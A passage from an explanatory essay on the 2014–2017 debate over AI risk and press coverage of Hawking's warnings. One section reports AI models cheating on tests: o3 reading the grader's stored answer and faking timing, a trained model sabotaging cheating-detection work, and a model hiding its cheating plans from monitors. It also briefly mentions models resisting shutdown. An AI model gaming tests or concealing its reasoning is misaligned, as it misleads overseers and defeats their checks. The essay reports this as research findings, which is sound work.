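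Competence makes matters worse for the ants. If the anthill is on the best of ten sites and the other nine have no ants, an engineer who carefully compares all ten will flood it every time, while a lazy one who picks at random will flood it only one time in ten.

Applied to AI, the argument has five steps:

1. A system chooses the actions that score best on some measure.
2. The measure leaves out something that people care about.
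3. The system is capable enough to find high-scoring actions that its designers never considered.
4. Some of those actions destroy what the measure left out.
5. The system has enough power to carry them out before anybody can stop it.

None of the steps involves feelings or consciousness. "Goal" here means only that the system's behavior reliably tends towards a result, as a heat-seeking missile's does. The Future of Life Institute remarks that a person chased by such a missile would not be comforted by the thought that machines can't have goals.

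Much simpler programs had already gone through the first three steps. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, at the University of Sussex, used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the circuits it designed was a radio, which picked up the signal from nearby computers instead of producing its own. A reader of SelfAwarePatterns described a similar case, in which a program had to design a jointed robot body to cover as much ground as possible in a given time. The program produced a tower that fell over.

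Many AI researchers accepted this part of the argument. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Popular Science for *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that he wanted to make sure systems with high-level goals did not achieve them in some dramatically unexpected way. But he said an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us." Hawking's ant story does little to support the idea of a takeover, because the engineer in it has overwhelming power from the start. Hawking had a separate reason for expecting machines to gain such power. He thought an intelligence explosion could put them further above people in intelligence than people are above snails.

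The comparison also leaves out that people choose how to train machines, whereas ants have no say in what engineers want. People do sometimes protect small creatures. In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee because it threatened the snail darter, a fish about three inches long that Congress had protected through the Endangered Species Act. The following year Congress exempted the dam from the act, and the valley was flooded. So writing protection into the goal can work, provided that it isn't removed when it becomes expensive.

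### Pinker on safeguards

Pinker had dealt with badly specified goals in his January essay, nine months before Hawking's answers. He considered an AI so clever at pursuing one goal, such as commandeering energy, that it ignores another, such as human safety. He thought this could happen only if AI arrived faster than engineers could design precautions. He wrote that engineers would need the kind of common sense that already goes into designing cars, space heaters and table saws, not a new moral philosophy.

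Table saws were a poor example of engineers' common sense making machines safe. They injure roughly 30,000 Americans a year. Around 2000, the inventor Steve Gass offered the big manufacturers a brake that stops the blade within milliseconds of its touching skin. They declined, and he had to start his own company to sell it. Engineers knew how to make the saws safer, but the brake would have cost the manufacturers money, and the injuries happened to other people.

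Pinker's more general point still holds. Saws injure people one at a time, and makers, courts and regulators can learn from each accident. If AI also improved slowly and failed in small ways first, there would be "plenty of time for feedback from incremental implementations," as he put it.

### Would a clever machine know what people meant?

Tegmark told Scientific American that instructing AI not to hurt people would not be enough to make it safe. He said smart machines that obey "will do exactly what we tell them to do; literally." He compared the problem to King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold, which also turned his food and his daughter to gold.

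Pinker replied to this kind of example in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He argued that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence, so a machine clever enough to rewire human brains would hardly think that "make people happy" means putting everyone on a dopamine drip, as in the scenario Musk had described to Tyson.

Pinker, not Tegmark, was right about whether intelligent machines would understand what people meant. The language models of the 2020s are good at working out what people mean from vague and badly worded requests. If someone asked one for the Midas touch, it would very likely ask whether they wanted their food to turn to gold too.

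But it is possible to understand a wish without sharing it, as a swindler does with his victims' hopes. Pinker wrote in 2015 that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." That principle may explain why a clever machine need not want power, but it also implies that the machine need not want what its owner wants. Pinker could answer that engineers will build machines that want to be helpful, and companies do try to. But then safety depends on how well they succeed, and the machine's intelligence does not guarantee that they will.

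### Models that cheat on tests

By 2025 researchers could test this on real systems. In June of that year METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes cheated on its tasks. In one, METR had asked it to write a fast program to compute running totals. The scoring software had already worked out the correct answer to check the result, and o3 found that answer in the computer's memory and returned it. It also interfered with the timing, so its program appeared extremely fast.

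METR found cheating in about 30 percent of o3's attempts at one set of AI research tasks, where the model could often read the scoring code. The rate was below 1 percent on a larger set of mostly software tasks, where it usually couldn't.

When METR asked o3 ten times whether this behavior matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time. Pinker was right that an advanced system would understand what people meant, but in these cases the understanding did not prevent the cheating. The likely cause is that developers train such models partly by rewarding programs that pass automatic tests, and a program can pass a test without doing the job. This behavior closely fits the first three steps of Hawking's argument but does not support the fifth, since o3 had no power over anything important and spoiled only a few test results.

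In November 2025 Anthropic published an experiment that complicates all of these arguments. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming, then trained it on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. One trick was to make the program quit with a signal meaning "success" before any test had run. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

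The researchers then repeated the training with a message telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but the other misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent. They attribute this to models learning from human writing, in which people who cheat tend to have other vices. A model that learned to cheat against its instructions seems to have picked up some of those vices, and permission to cheat broke the connection between them and cheating.

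Pinker was right that intelligence alone does not produce hostility, since the same model behaved much better after a small change to its instructions. But he considered only evolution as a source of hostility, and a machine can apparently acquire something similar from human writing. Krauss was right that machines would learn human characteristics, though he mentioned only the attractive ones. Hawking contrasted malice with competence too sharply, because the sabotage looked more like malice than like the indifference people show to ants.

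These episodes also support some of what Pinker said about feedback. Researchers caught the cheating in tests, before it had done serious harm, and one remedy took only a sentence. But he had counted on progress being "hype-defyingly slow," and it has not been. Feedback also works only if people can see the fault. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that when it penalized a model for writing down plans to cheat while working through a problem, the model kept cheating but often stopped mentioning the plan.

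## 2015 and 2016: the case for other problems first

The *priorities argument* is the claim that attention and money should go to other problems before risks from future AI. A person could make this argument and still accept everything Hawking said about competent machines with the wrong goals. In 2015 and 2016, people made it in three ways. Nye put poverty and climate change ahead of AI. Others agreed that AI was dangerous but wanted to start with its nearer effects, such as lost jobs. A third group objected to talk of extinction because they believed it drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

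### Clean water before robots

In his August 2016 video for Big Think, Nye said that two billion people had no electricity and were not concerned about a computer that decides to crash subway cars. He looked forward to the day when everybody had clean water and good electricity, "and then we can take these meetings about the problems of artificial intelligence."

He had been saying this since early 2015. According to Raw Story, he imagined the robots arriving in western China and finding nowhere to plug in. In March he told StarTalk listeners that a fifth of the world's people had no electricity, and asked why anyone in East Africa would care if a superintelligence took over Chicago.

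Nye's numbers were too high. About a billion people, or one in seven, lacked electricity in 2016. Two billion is closer to the number who had no safe drinking water at home, so he may have confused the two figures. His argument is about as strong with the correct one.

Nye's claim about Chicago is the weaker of his two. Poor people can ignore a disaster limited to crashed subway trains, but a machine that took land and resources for its own ends, as Hawking feared, would have no reason to spare East Africa. Lesser harms from AI reach poor countries too. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a 2024 article, also suggests that wealthy people decide which dangers count. But it predicts that AI-driven misinformation will do more damage in poorer countries, and cites the misinformation that spread in Kenya even before language models.

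Nye's other claim, that poor people's needs should come first, is much stronger. Unsafe water and poor sanitation were killing roughly 800,000 people a year, and engineers already knew how to fix both. Superintelligence wasn't killing anyone, and nobody knew how to prevent the harm it might do.

Taken literally, though, Nye's order of priorities would have postponed the meetings about AI indefinitely, because some 670 million people still had no electricity in 2023. He also didn't apply the rule to his own causes. He runs the Planetary Society, which promotes space exploration. Digital Trends interviewed him about its campaign to raise money and awareness for asteroid defense, even though people without clean water have no more reason to think about asteroids than about AI. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid, and Nye told Discover that "it worked". The collision shortened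 the asteroid's orbit by about half an hour.

Nye could have answered that astronomers know how to find asteroids and engineers know how to push them, whereas in 2016 nobody was sure what an AI safety research program should do. That would have been a stronger argument than the one about electricity, because it concerns what the money can achieve.

He felt most strongly about the climate. He called climate change "the most serious problem facing humankind" in a clip transcribed in Grabien's *Bill Nye*, and National Geographic (2015) reported that he thought it a greater threat to survival than the Second World War. He was not comparing it with AI in either case. Tegmark did compare the two in an August 2017 interview reposted by The Verge Today, and he gave AI priority. He said climate change might create huge problems in 50 or 100 years, but that many leading AI researchers expected superhuman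 intelligence sooner.

Tegmark was too relaxed about the climate. Heat waves were already killing people when he spoke, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than the pre-industrial average. Nye didn't worry enough about AI. Inverse quoted him as answering "No! No." when an interviewer raised the futurist Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029. Both problems have grown worse at the same time, so governments have not been able to finish with one before starting on the other.

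### Rees on unlikely catastrophes

Rees had already given the fullest reply to this kind of argument in a Harvard lecture in November 2014. *The world in 2050 and beyond* (Rees 2014) began with asteroids, which Rees said did not keep him awake at night. A body a few kilometers across hits the Earth about once in ten million years. He multiplied probability by consequences, as an insurer would, and concluded that reducing the risk was worth a billion dollars a year.

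He did not show his calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. If such an impact killed half of the 7.2 billion people then alive, that would average 360 deaths a year over ten million years. If a billion dollars a year prevented them all, each life saved would cost about $2.8 million, less than the roughly $9 million the US Department of Transportation was then willing to spend to save one.

It can be worth spending money to prevent even a very unlikely disaster. In a 2014 interview for the World Economic Forum, *The overlooked risks that threaten our world*, Rees said that governments and companies neglected such disasters for much the same reason that people are tempted to skip their house insurance. Huw Price, who founded the Cambridge center with him, later turned the idea into a rule for safety. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Price argued that the worse a failure would be, the more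 improbable it has to be before people can ignore it.

Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact by counting craters, but there is no record of past superintelligences. Rees admitted that where understanding is shaky, "we can't really assign a probability." He took this as a reason for caution, since nobody can be sure a disaster is extremely unlikely either. He liked to say that the unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable. (He later credited the line to the statistician Nate Silver, who had taken the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling's remarks on Pearl Harbor.) But a skeptic can cite the same ignorance to deny that a disaster is likely enough to justify spending any money on it.

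Rees told Scientific American in *Meet the Co-Founder of an Apocalypse Think Tank* that his center would have justified its existence if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by only one part in a million. If the catastrophe would kill everybody, that reduction saves about 7,000 lives on average, which is excellent value for a small research center. But nobody could detect so small a change, so the evidence would look the same whether the researchers had achieved it, had no effect, or made the danger slightly worse.

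Some of the disagreement between Nye and Rees was moral. Nye was talking about people who needed water now. Rees borrowed a question from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked how much worse it is to kill everyone than to kill 90 percent of people. Someone who counts only the dead will say slightly worse, but someone who also counts the people who would never be born may say incomparably worse, and will give even a small chance of extinction enormous weight.

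Rees never put AI at the top of his list. In 2015 he told Scientific American that "bioerror and bioterror" ranked highest for the next 10 to 20 years. In his Harvard lecture, he predicted that modern societies would be vulnerable to breakdown as soon as hospitals overflowed, which would happen while a pandemic's fatality rate was still a fraction of one percent. Covid-19 had roughly that fatality rate before vaccines, and the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years. Hospitals did overflow in Lombardy, New York and Delhi, but supplies of food and electricity mostly continued.

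Rees (2021), in *How easy would it be to snuff out humanity this century?*, complained that even rich countries had been unprepared for Covid. He was right, although he had underestimated how well societies would hold together. Covid is good evidence for preparing for disasters in advance. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar dangers, because pandemics are among the oldest dangers.

### Where the next dollar goes furthest

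Another reply to Nye is that fewer people were working on AI risk, which could justify funding it even if it wasn't the bigger problem. In his Harvard lecture, Rees noted that people discussed climate and the environment widely, while the dangers of new technology were "still under-discussed." When few people work on a problem, the cheapest and most useful projects may still be unfunded. Around 2015, aid donors were spending about $7 billion a year on water and sanitation, so Musk's $10 million pledge for AI safety would have covered about half a day of that spending.

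An example with invented numbers shows how the reasoning works. Over 20 years, unsafe water will kill 10 million people, and a charity can save one life for every $5,000 it receives. An AI catastrophe would kill a billion people, and an extra $10 million of research would cut its probability by a hundredth of its current value.

| Invented figures | Unsafe water | AI catastrophe, if the chance is 1 in 1,000 | AI catastrophe, if the chance is 1 in 100,000 |
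|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths over 20 years | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Lives an extra $10 million saves, on average | 2,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

If the chance is 1 in 1,000, unsafe water is ten times as important in total, but the extra money does five times as much good in AI research. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the extra money does 20 times as much good if spent on water. At 1 in 5,000, it does the same amount of good in either area.

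If somebody made up the figure of 1 in 1,000, nobody knows which column applies. A defender of AI research could give the two columns equal weight and get an average of 5,050 lives, still more than twice the figure for water, but only because the larger invented number dominates the average. Anyone could use the same method to justify any project by inventing a big enough disaster. Skeptics are entitled to ask for evidence that the danger is real, and also for evidence that research reduces it, since the "hundredth" is a guess too.

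In 2015 such evidence consisted mostly of arguments like Good's and surveys of what researchers expected. Since then, researchers have watched AI systems cheat on tests and resist shutdown, and have found methods that reduce some of this behavior. These findings don't establish a probability of catastrophe, but guesses about it now have some basis. AI safety also receives far more money than it did in 2015, so an extra dollar probably achieves less than it would have then.

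### Jobs, hacking and weapons

Krauss was more worried about what AI might do before it became as capable as people. In a comment quoted in Arizona State University's *How Worried Should We Be About Artificial Intelligence?*, he listed "massive unemployment" and "new vulnerabilities to hacking," and said that sophisticated attacks could make online information unreliable and weaken national infrastructure. But he also said it was important "to explore all the possibilities, both good and bad, now."

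Rees told Scientific American that some AI experts considered human-level AI very remote and wanted people to concentrate on "dumb autonomous robots" such as military drones. Nye doesn't belong in this group, because he was relaxed about automation too. In Big Think's *Hey Bill Nye! Will We All Lose Our Jobs to Robots?*, he was happy for robots to weld, drive trains and pack warehouse orders.

Hawking took both near and distant dangers seriously. In the October 2015 Reddit answers that Tegmark reprinted, he responded to a question about technological unemployment. He said everyone could enjoy "a life of luxurious leisure" if people shared the wealth that machines produced, but most people could end up "miserably poor" if the machines' owners lobbied successfully against sharing it. He thought the trend was towards the second outcome.

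A graduate in AI asked Hawking whether his warnings concerned current systems or the distant future. Hawking answered "The latter" and explained that making AI beneficial might take decades, so the research should start now "rather than the night before the first strong AI is switched on." But that July he and Tegmark had signed an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, which the signatories expected to be feasible within years.

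Hawking's best-known statement on inequality appeared in The Guardian in December 2016, after Britain had voted to leave the European Union and the United States had elected Donald Trump. Hawking (2016) wrote in *This is the most dangerous time for our planet* that AI was likely to extend job losses "deep into the middle classes," leaving only the most caring, creative or supervisory roles. This would widen inequality, and phones would make it visible to the poor. He noted that more people in sub-Saharan Africa had a telephone than had access to clean water, which fits poorly with Nye's remarks about places where nobody had ever made a call.

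Hawking went on to discuss climate change, food production, overpopulation and epidemic disease, and wanted governments to retrain people who lost their jobs and support them in the meantime. Physics Today's *Earth faces almost certain disaster thanks to humans, says Hawking* (2016) reported that in January he had named nuclear war, global warming and engineered viruses among the biggest threats. The Guardian article does not mention superintelligence and discusses AI only as a threat to jobs, which gives some support to people who wanted to start with nearer harms. GeekWire wrote that this warning "cuts closer to home" than his earlier ones about runaway AI and aliens.

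Ten years later, there is no mass unemployment, but there are signs of trouble for beginners. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Hawking also misjudged how safe creative jobs would be, since writing and illustration were among the first things the new systems did well.

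Krauss's views on hacking and information have held up better. In early 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after criminals used fake video of its executives to deceive an employee in Hong Kong. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. As for weapons, both sides in Ukraine have used drones that can complete an attack by themselves after the operator loses the signal.

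These harms all came before any machine took control from people, so those who called them nearer were right about the order. But a more distant harm may take longer to prepare for, so, as with Krauss's 120 years, knowing the order isn't enough to decide when to begin work on each.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Dennett's complaint, that alarm about superintelligence distracted people from a more pressing problem, differs from both of these arguments. Someone who thinks extinction is the most important danger can still wonder whether talking about it leaves less attention for everything else. In October 2016 Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made this complaint in Nature, arguing that fears about the future of AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. They cited, among other examples, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants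 would reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the software had wrongly rated 45 percent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants.

Stories about superintelligence may have an unfair advantage because they are vivid. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, based on interviews from 2022, quotes an academic who admired the "wonderful stories" in the books by Tegmark and Bostrom but added that a subject being easy to talk about doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. In 2023 the editors of Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today," and Price wrote *Big bang, low bar* partly to answer them. His rule about disastrous failures gives a reason not to ignore extinction, but finding out whether discussing extinction crowds out other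 subjects would take evidence.

The best evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. They divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and, in the later experiments, how likely those harms were within ten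 years and how much they would matter.

The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised the rating of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In every group of the third and largest experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

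One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the threshold. In the third experiment, the rating rose by a statistically insignificant 0.11.

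These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but weaker evidence about what worried Crawford and Calo. The participants read a few headlines once and rated each danger separately, so they could rate all of them highly. Newspapers have limited space, though, and a minister who spends the afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on sentencing software. The participants also answered in 2024, when bias and misinformation were already familiar, while many readers in 2015 had barely heard of them. Hoes was right to be careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of present ones.

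Warnings about extinction may not have distracted many people anyway. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have failed to mobilize the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, Hawking's article about middle-class jobs was a better way to alarm the public than his remarks about the end of the human race.

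Talk of extinction has not obviously distracted lawmakers either. In May 2025, two years after hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a public statement on the risk of extinction, the US Congress's Take It Down Act became law. The act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and required websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Congress might have acted sooner without the talk of extinction, but nobody has measured that effect.

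## How the press reported the scientists, 2014 to 2017

The amount of newspaper coverage given to talk of extinction partly determines whether it crowds out other subjects. Most people who heard Hawking's warnings got them from a headline or a short news story, and editors decided which sentence went at the top.

### One article under two headlines

Two outlets ran nearly the same text of the four-author article in 2014, so their headlines can be compared directly. The Huffington Post's headline in April, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*, named none of the authors. The Independent's headline on May 1 began with Hawking's name, followed by a sentence in quotation marks that does not appear in the article. It mentioned the film *Transcendence* and included the question "are we taking AI seriously enough?" The line below the headline described Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek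 only as "a group of leading scientists".

The text itself hardly changed. In the version that Wei copied out, the institutes working on the problem are "small," and the closing appeal is to everyone, "not only scientists, industrialists and generals." The Independent trimmed these phrases, but that can't have much affected how many people noticed the article.

The second version seems to have been covered more widely. The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk posted a notice, *Complacency in the face of AI risk*, about the first version, but three of the four authors were its advisers. After May 1, the article was covered by io9, the Daily Dot, a bioethics newsletter and the engineering trade magazine Electronic Design, which ran *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*. All four gave Hawking the most prominence.

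This fits the idea that Hawking's name drew readers to the story, but it is only suggestive. A handful of surviving pages is a poor measure of readership. The Independent also had different readers, published later, and added both Hawking and the film to the headline. Hawking had co-written the first version too, so his byline alone was evidently not enough. A proper test would show the same article to two random groups of readers under different headlines and count the clicks.

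Writers at the time disagreed about whether the article had attracted much attention. Klee, in *Stephen Hawking did not just predict the end of civilization*, joked that it had sent the world's population into "a tailspin of abject fear." Symons, in *What's the big deal with artificial intelligence?*, thought it had received only modest attention for an article published by two major outlets. He quoted James Hamblin of The Atlantic, who said he already had "a hundred thousand things" to be concerned about and wondered whether he seriously needed to add a singularity.

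Klee complained that io9 should have stressed the word "could" in its headline, in which Hawking says that AI could be our "worst mistake in history." He missed the headline's bigger fault, which was applying the phrase to AI itself. Hawking and his co-authors had used it about dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction. A reader who saw only the headline would think that the four scientists opposed building AI, when they were asking for more research on its risks.

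Klee then erred in the opposite direction by reducing the article to a suggestion that computers shouldn't be in charge of nuclear weapons. The passage he quoted stops just before the question of whether people will be able to control AI. Four years later, the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* quoted the article's lines about ending war, disease and poverty as an example of grand hopes for the technology. All these readings except io9's have some basis in the article.

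### How "if" became "when"

Hawking's Reddit answers of October 2015 are a clearer case of a headline changing a claim. The teacher who asked him about "The Terminator Conversation" had complained that the media often presented Hawking's views as a belief in evil machines. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented what people said, then gave his answer about competence and the flooded anthill.

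The Independent reported Hawking's remarks under a headline saying that AI "could wipe out humanity when it gets too clever," since "humans will be like ants." Hawking had said that people would be in trouble if a machine's goals "aren't aligned with ours." The headline left out the goals and mentioned only cleverness, which he treated as dangerous only in combination with the wrong goals. It also turned his closing advice, "Let's not place humanity in the position of those ants," into a forecast.

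Hawking wanted researchers to aim for beneficial intelligence instead of undirected intelligence. If intelligence alone were fatal, the sensible response would be to stop making machines more intelligent.

The story was much better than its headline. It quoted the answer about competence at length, although it left out his remark about the media. It also reported that AI might be the best thing ever to happen to humanity, and that people should not trust anyone who was sure it would, or wouldn't, arrive in their lifetime. But the reporter slipped once, in a sentence leading into the part about jobs, by assuming that robots would kill people. The sentence began, "Before the robots become so powerful that they accidentally kill us," and said only that they might take people's jobs.

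News agencies used films in a similar way. In their December 2014 story on the BBC interview, Ingham and Mollard mentioned HAL 9000, *I, Robot* and *The Terminator* before they mentioned Hawking. Later in the story, though, four of the six experts they interviewed doubted him. They also quoted Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, who wrote that failed predictions that AI would arrive within 15 to 25 years "have littered the field."

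### Counting the articles

Several groups have analyzed large numbers of articles to check whether the press was mostly alarmist, as many AI researchers believed. Their results mostly contradict that belief.

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) is the most informative study for this period. Eric Horvitz had told Fortune that he did not expect people to lose control of AI. He and Ethan Fast, of Stanford, collected more than 3 million New York Times articles from January 1986 to the middle of 2016 and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence," "AI" or "robot." Three paid online workers rated each paragraph from pessimistic to optimistic and marked which hopes and fears from a list they found in it.

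Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the 30 years. Both kinds multiplied after 2009, but the ratio stayed about the same. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI, however, was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s. A program trained on the workers' labels found a similar trend in Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015.

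These results are compatible, because an article can be positive about driverless cars and still mention a runaway machine. They may also explain why the press seemed so gloomy to people in the field. Suppose a newspaper used to print 100 articles a year about AI, and 2 of them mentioned loss of control. If it now prints 200 and the share has tripled, 12 mention it. A researcher who notices such articles sees six times as many as before, although the other 188 don't mention loss of control at all.

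The figures on loss of control are rough. The workers marked this fear only 231 times in 30 years, an average of fewer than eight times a year. To avoid missing cases, Fast and Horvitz counted a fear if even one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on fears about military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. The workers also agreed only 70 percent of the time on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic.

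Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, tested the complaint that press coverage of AI was negative. They used a Google program to score the emotional tone of news from 1956 to 2018 and found no support for the complaint. They used the name "Terminator Syndrome" for the belief that bad press and pictures from the film are to blame for public worry about AI. They thought this belief was itself harmful because it could discourage scientists from talking to journalists and the public.

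Tone is an imperfect guide to alarm, though. A program might well give a positive score to a sentence about a brilliant machine that easily outwits its makers. Fast and Horvitz used human readers partly because ordinary sentiment analysis does not distinguish optimism from pessimism.

A more recent study, *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025), has the same weakness. It covers 22,230 articles published between 2006 and July 2024 by ten technology sites, including Wired, TechCrunch and The Verge. A language model trained on tweets scored how positive, neutral and negative each article was. Positive tone generally outweighed negative, but in 2017 the positive share was the lowest of any year and about equal to the negative share. Hawking gave his Lisbon speech that year, but one can't tell from the scores what the writers were unhappy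 about. The study also sorted the articles by topic, and neither extinction nor loss of control emerged as a separate topic.

J. Scott Brennen and his colleagues at Oxford analyzed eight months of reporting on artificial intelligence in six mainstream British outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new industry products (including running shoes and sex robots), announcements and initiatives. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice the share that relied on academics and six times the share that relied on government.

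Brennen's complaint was therefore almost the opposite of the AI researchers'. He thought journalists repeated companies' self-interested claims and seldom asked whether AI was the best solution to a problem. A follow-up study, *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, examines how British news outlets raised expectations of AI through their choice of sources and comparisons. The Oxford sample dates from 2018, just after the period, but product news was probably not rare in 2016 either.

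| Study | News examined | How it judged articles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | New York Times, 1986 to mid-2016 | Three human readers per paragraph | Two to three times as many optimistic as pessimistic, but growing fear of losing control |
| Garvey and Maskal | News from 1956 to 2018 | Google's tone-scoring program | No support for a negative bias |
| *A Longitudinal Analysis* | Ten technology sites, 2006 to July 2024 | Language model trained on tweets | Mostly positive, least so in 2017 |
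| Reuters Institute | Six British outlets, eight months | Subjects and sources | Industry products and executives dominate |

An article's tone depends heavily on its subject. In a mostly British sample of 90 newspaper articles about AI in health, *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* classed 78 as hopeful and 4 as negative. Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!*, emphasized fear spreading through AI headlines, but they studied news from well after 2017.

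AI news as a whole was probably not mostly alarmist, though the small part that dealt with superintelligence may have been. Fast and Horvitz's workers saw single paragraphs without the headline or picture, so a story like The Independent's on Hawking and the ants would have looked much milder to them than to someone glancing at the front of the website. The paragraphs also came from The New York Times, a sober newspaper. In 2018 the Royal Society noted that earlier work had concentrated on that newspaper, and asked for studies comparing tabloids with broadsheets.

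### Robot pictures and famous names

The roboticist Brooks (2017) opened a September 2017 essay with "We are surrounded by hysteria" about AI and robots, and gave two articles from the previous 48 hours as examples. One was a New York Times opinion piece by Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Brooks praised it for arguing against the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The other, the more alarming of the two, predicted that robots would take half of all jobs.

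The complaint about pictures is stronger, because people on both sides of the argument shared it. The Royal Society and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence held four workshops between May 2017 and May 2018, with more than 150 researchers, journalists, artists and others. Their report calls the Terminator "the image of choice" for many British outlets when the subject is AI safety. This was the participants' judgment, and nobody at the workshops counted pictures. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, in its list of myths about AI, also complained about articles that illustrated Hawking's warnings with an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon.

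The Royal Society attributed the choice of images more to economics than to malice. News outlets that depend on advertising need images that readers recognize at once, and hurried picture editors take them from existing stock. A badly chosen goal has no equally recognizable image. The choice is also partly a local habit; in Japan, people most often represent intelligent machines with Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat.

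Pictures like these especially undermine Hawking's point about malice, because a metal skeleton with red eyes looks hateful. They also make the subject look silly to anyone who knows how AI works. The Royal Society worried that exaggerated fears would draw attention away from problems such as biased decisions and the loss of privacy. In *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announced the report, the Society said it also wanted more varied images in order to secure public confidence in the technology, a reasonable aim only if the technology deserves that confidence.

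AI researchers also resented the famous names. A writer in Skeptic remarked that few of them had "the celebrity pull of Stephen Hawking," and that many were already answering questions about Skynet. It must be frustrating to study a subject for 20 years and then be asked to comment on a cosmologist's view of it. But Brennen's figures suggest that researchers' main competition for coverage came from chief executives and other people in industry, who supplied nearly twice as many stories as academics did.

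The best defense of the famous names is that hardly anyone had read about the question, though it had been around for decades. Good published his argument in 1965 and Solomonoff wrote his warning in 1967, both for specialists. Scientific American was frank that the difference by 2015 was who was worried. The magazine wrote that it was one thing for "an easily spooked public" to mistrust AI, "But Gates, Hawking and Musk?"

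This defense is mostly convincing, although fame was not strictly necessary. In 2009 The New York Times ran a front-page story about a meeting Horvitz had organized at Asilomar, in California, where computer scientists discussed whether people might lose control of AI. No celebrity was involved, and the reporter relied on people who knew the field. But Hawking, unlike those scientists, could make news again with every interview, even when he had little to add to the last one.

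### What drove the coverage

Hawking clearly prompted some of the coverage. AFP wrote that a dark view of AI had "returned to the headlines, thanks to British physicist Stephen Hawking," and The Independent would not have run its report on the ants without him. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2015 New York Times article that explains what leads "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking to worry," so by then naming the two men had become a standard way to introduce the subject.

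The broader trend is harder to credit to him or to the other scientists. Coverage of AI in The New York Times began to rise steeply in late 2009, more than four years before the article about *Transcendence*. Fast and Horvitz were not sure why, but they noted that the rise followed a revival of neural networks and the front-page story about Asilomar. By then, the paper had also reported the fear of losing control, which AI researchers had raised.

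In the later years, the scientists' effect on coverage is hard to separate from Musk's. He called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in October 2014, less than six weeks before Hawking spoke to the BBC, so any rise in coverage that winter could be due to either man or to both. By 2018 Musk appeared in 12 percent of the British articles in Brennen's sample. Some of those articles were probably about Tesla's cars, but no scientist appears in the main findings. Scientific American traced the statements of Gates, Hawking and Musk to Tegmark's initiative. If so, a scientist prompted all three. This is doubtful for Hawking's BBC interview, because the interviewer had asked about his new communication software.

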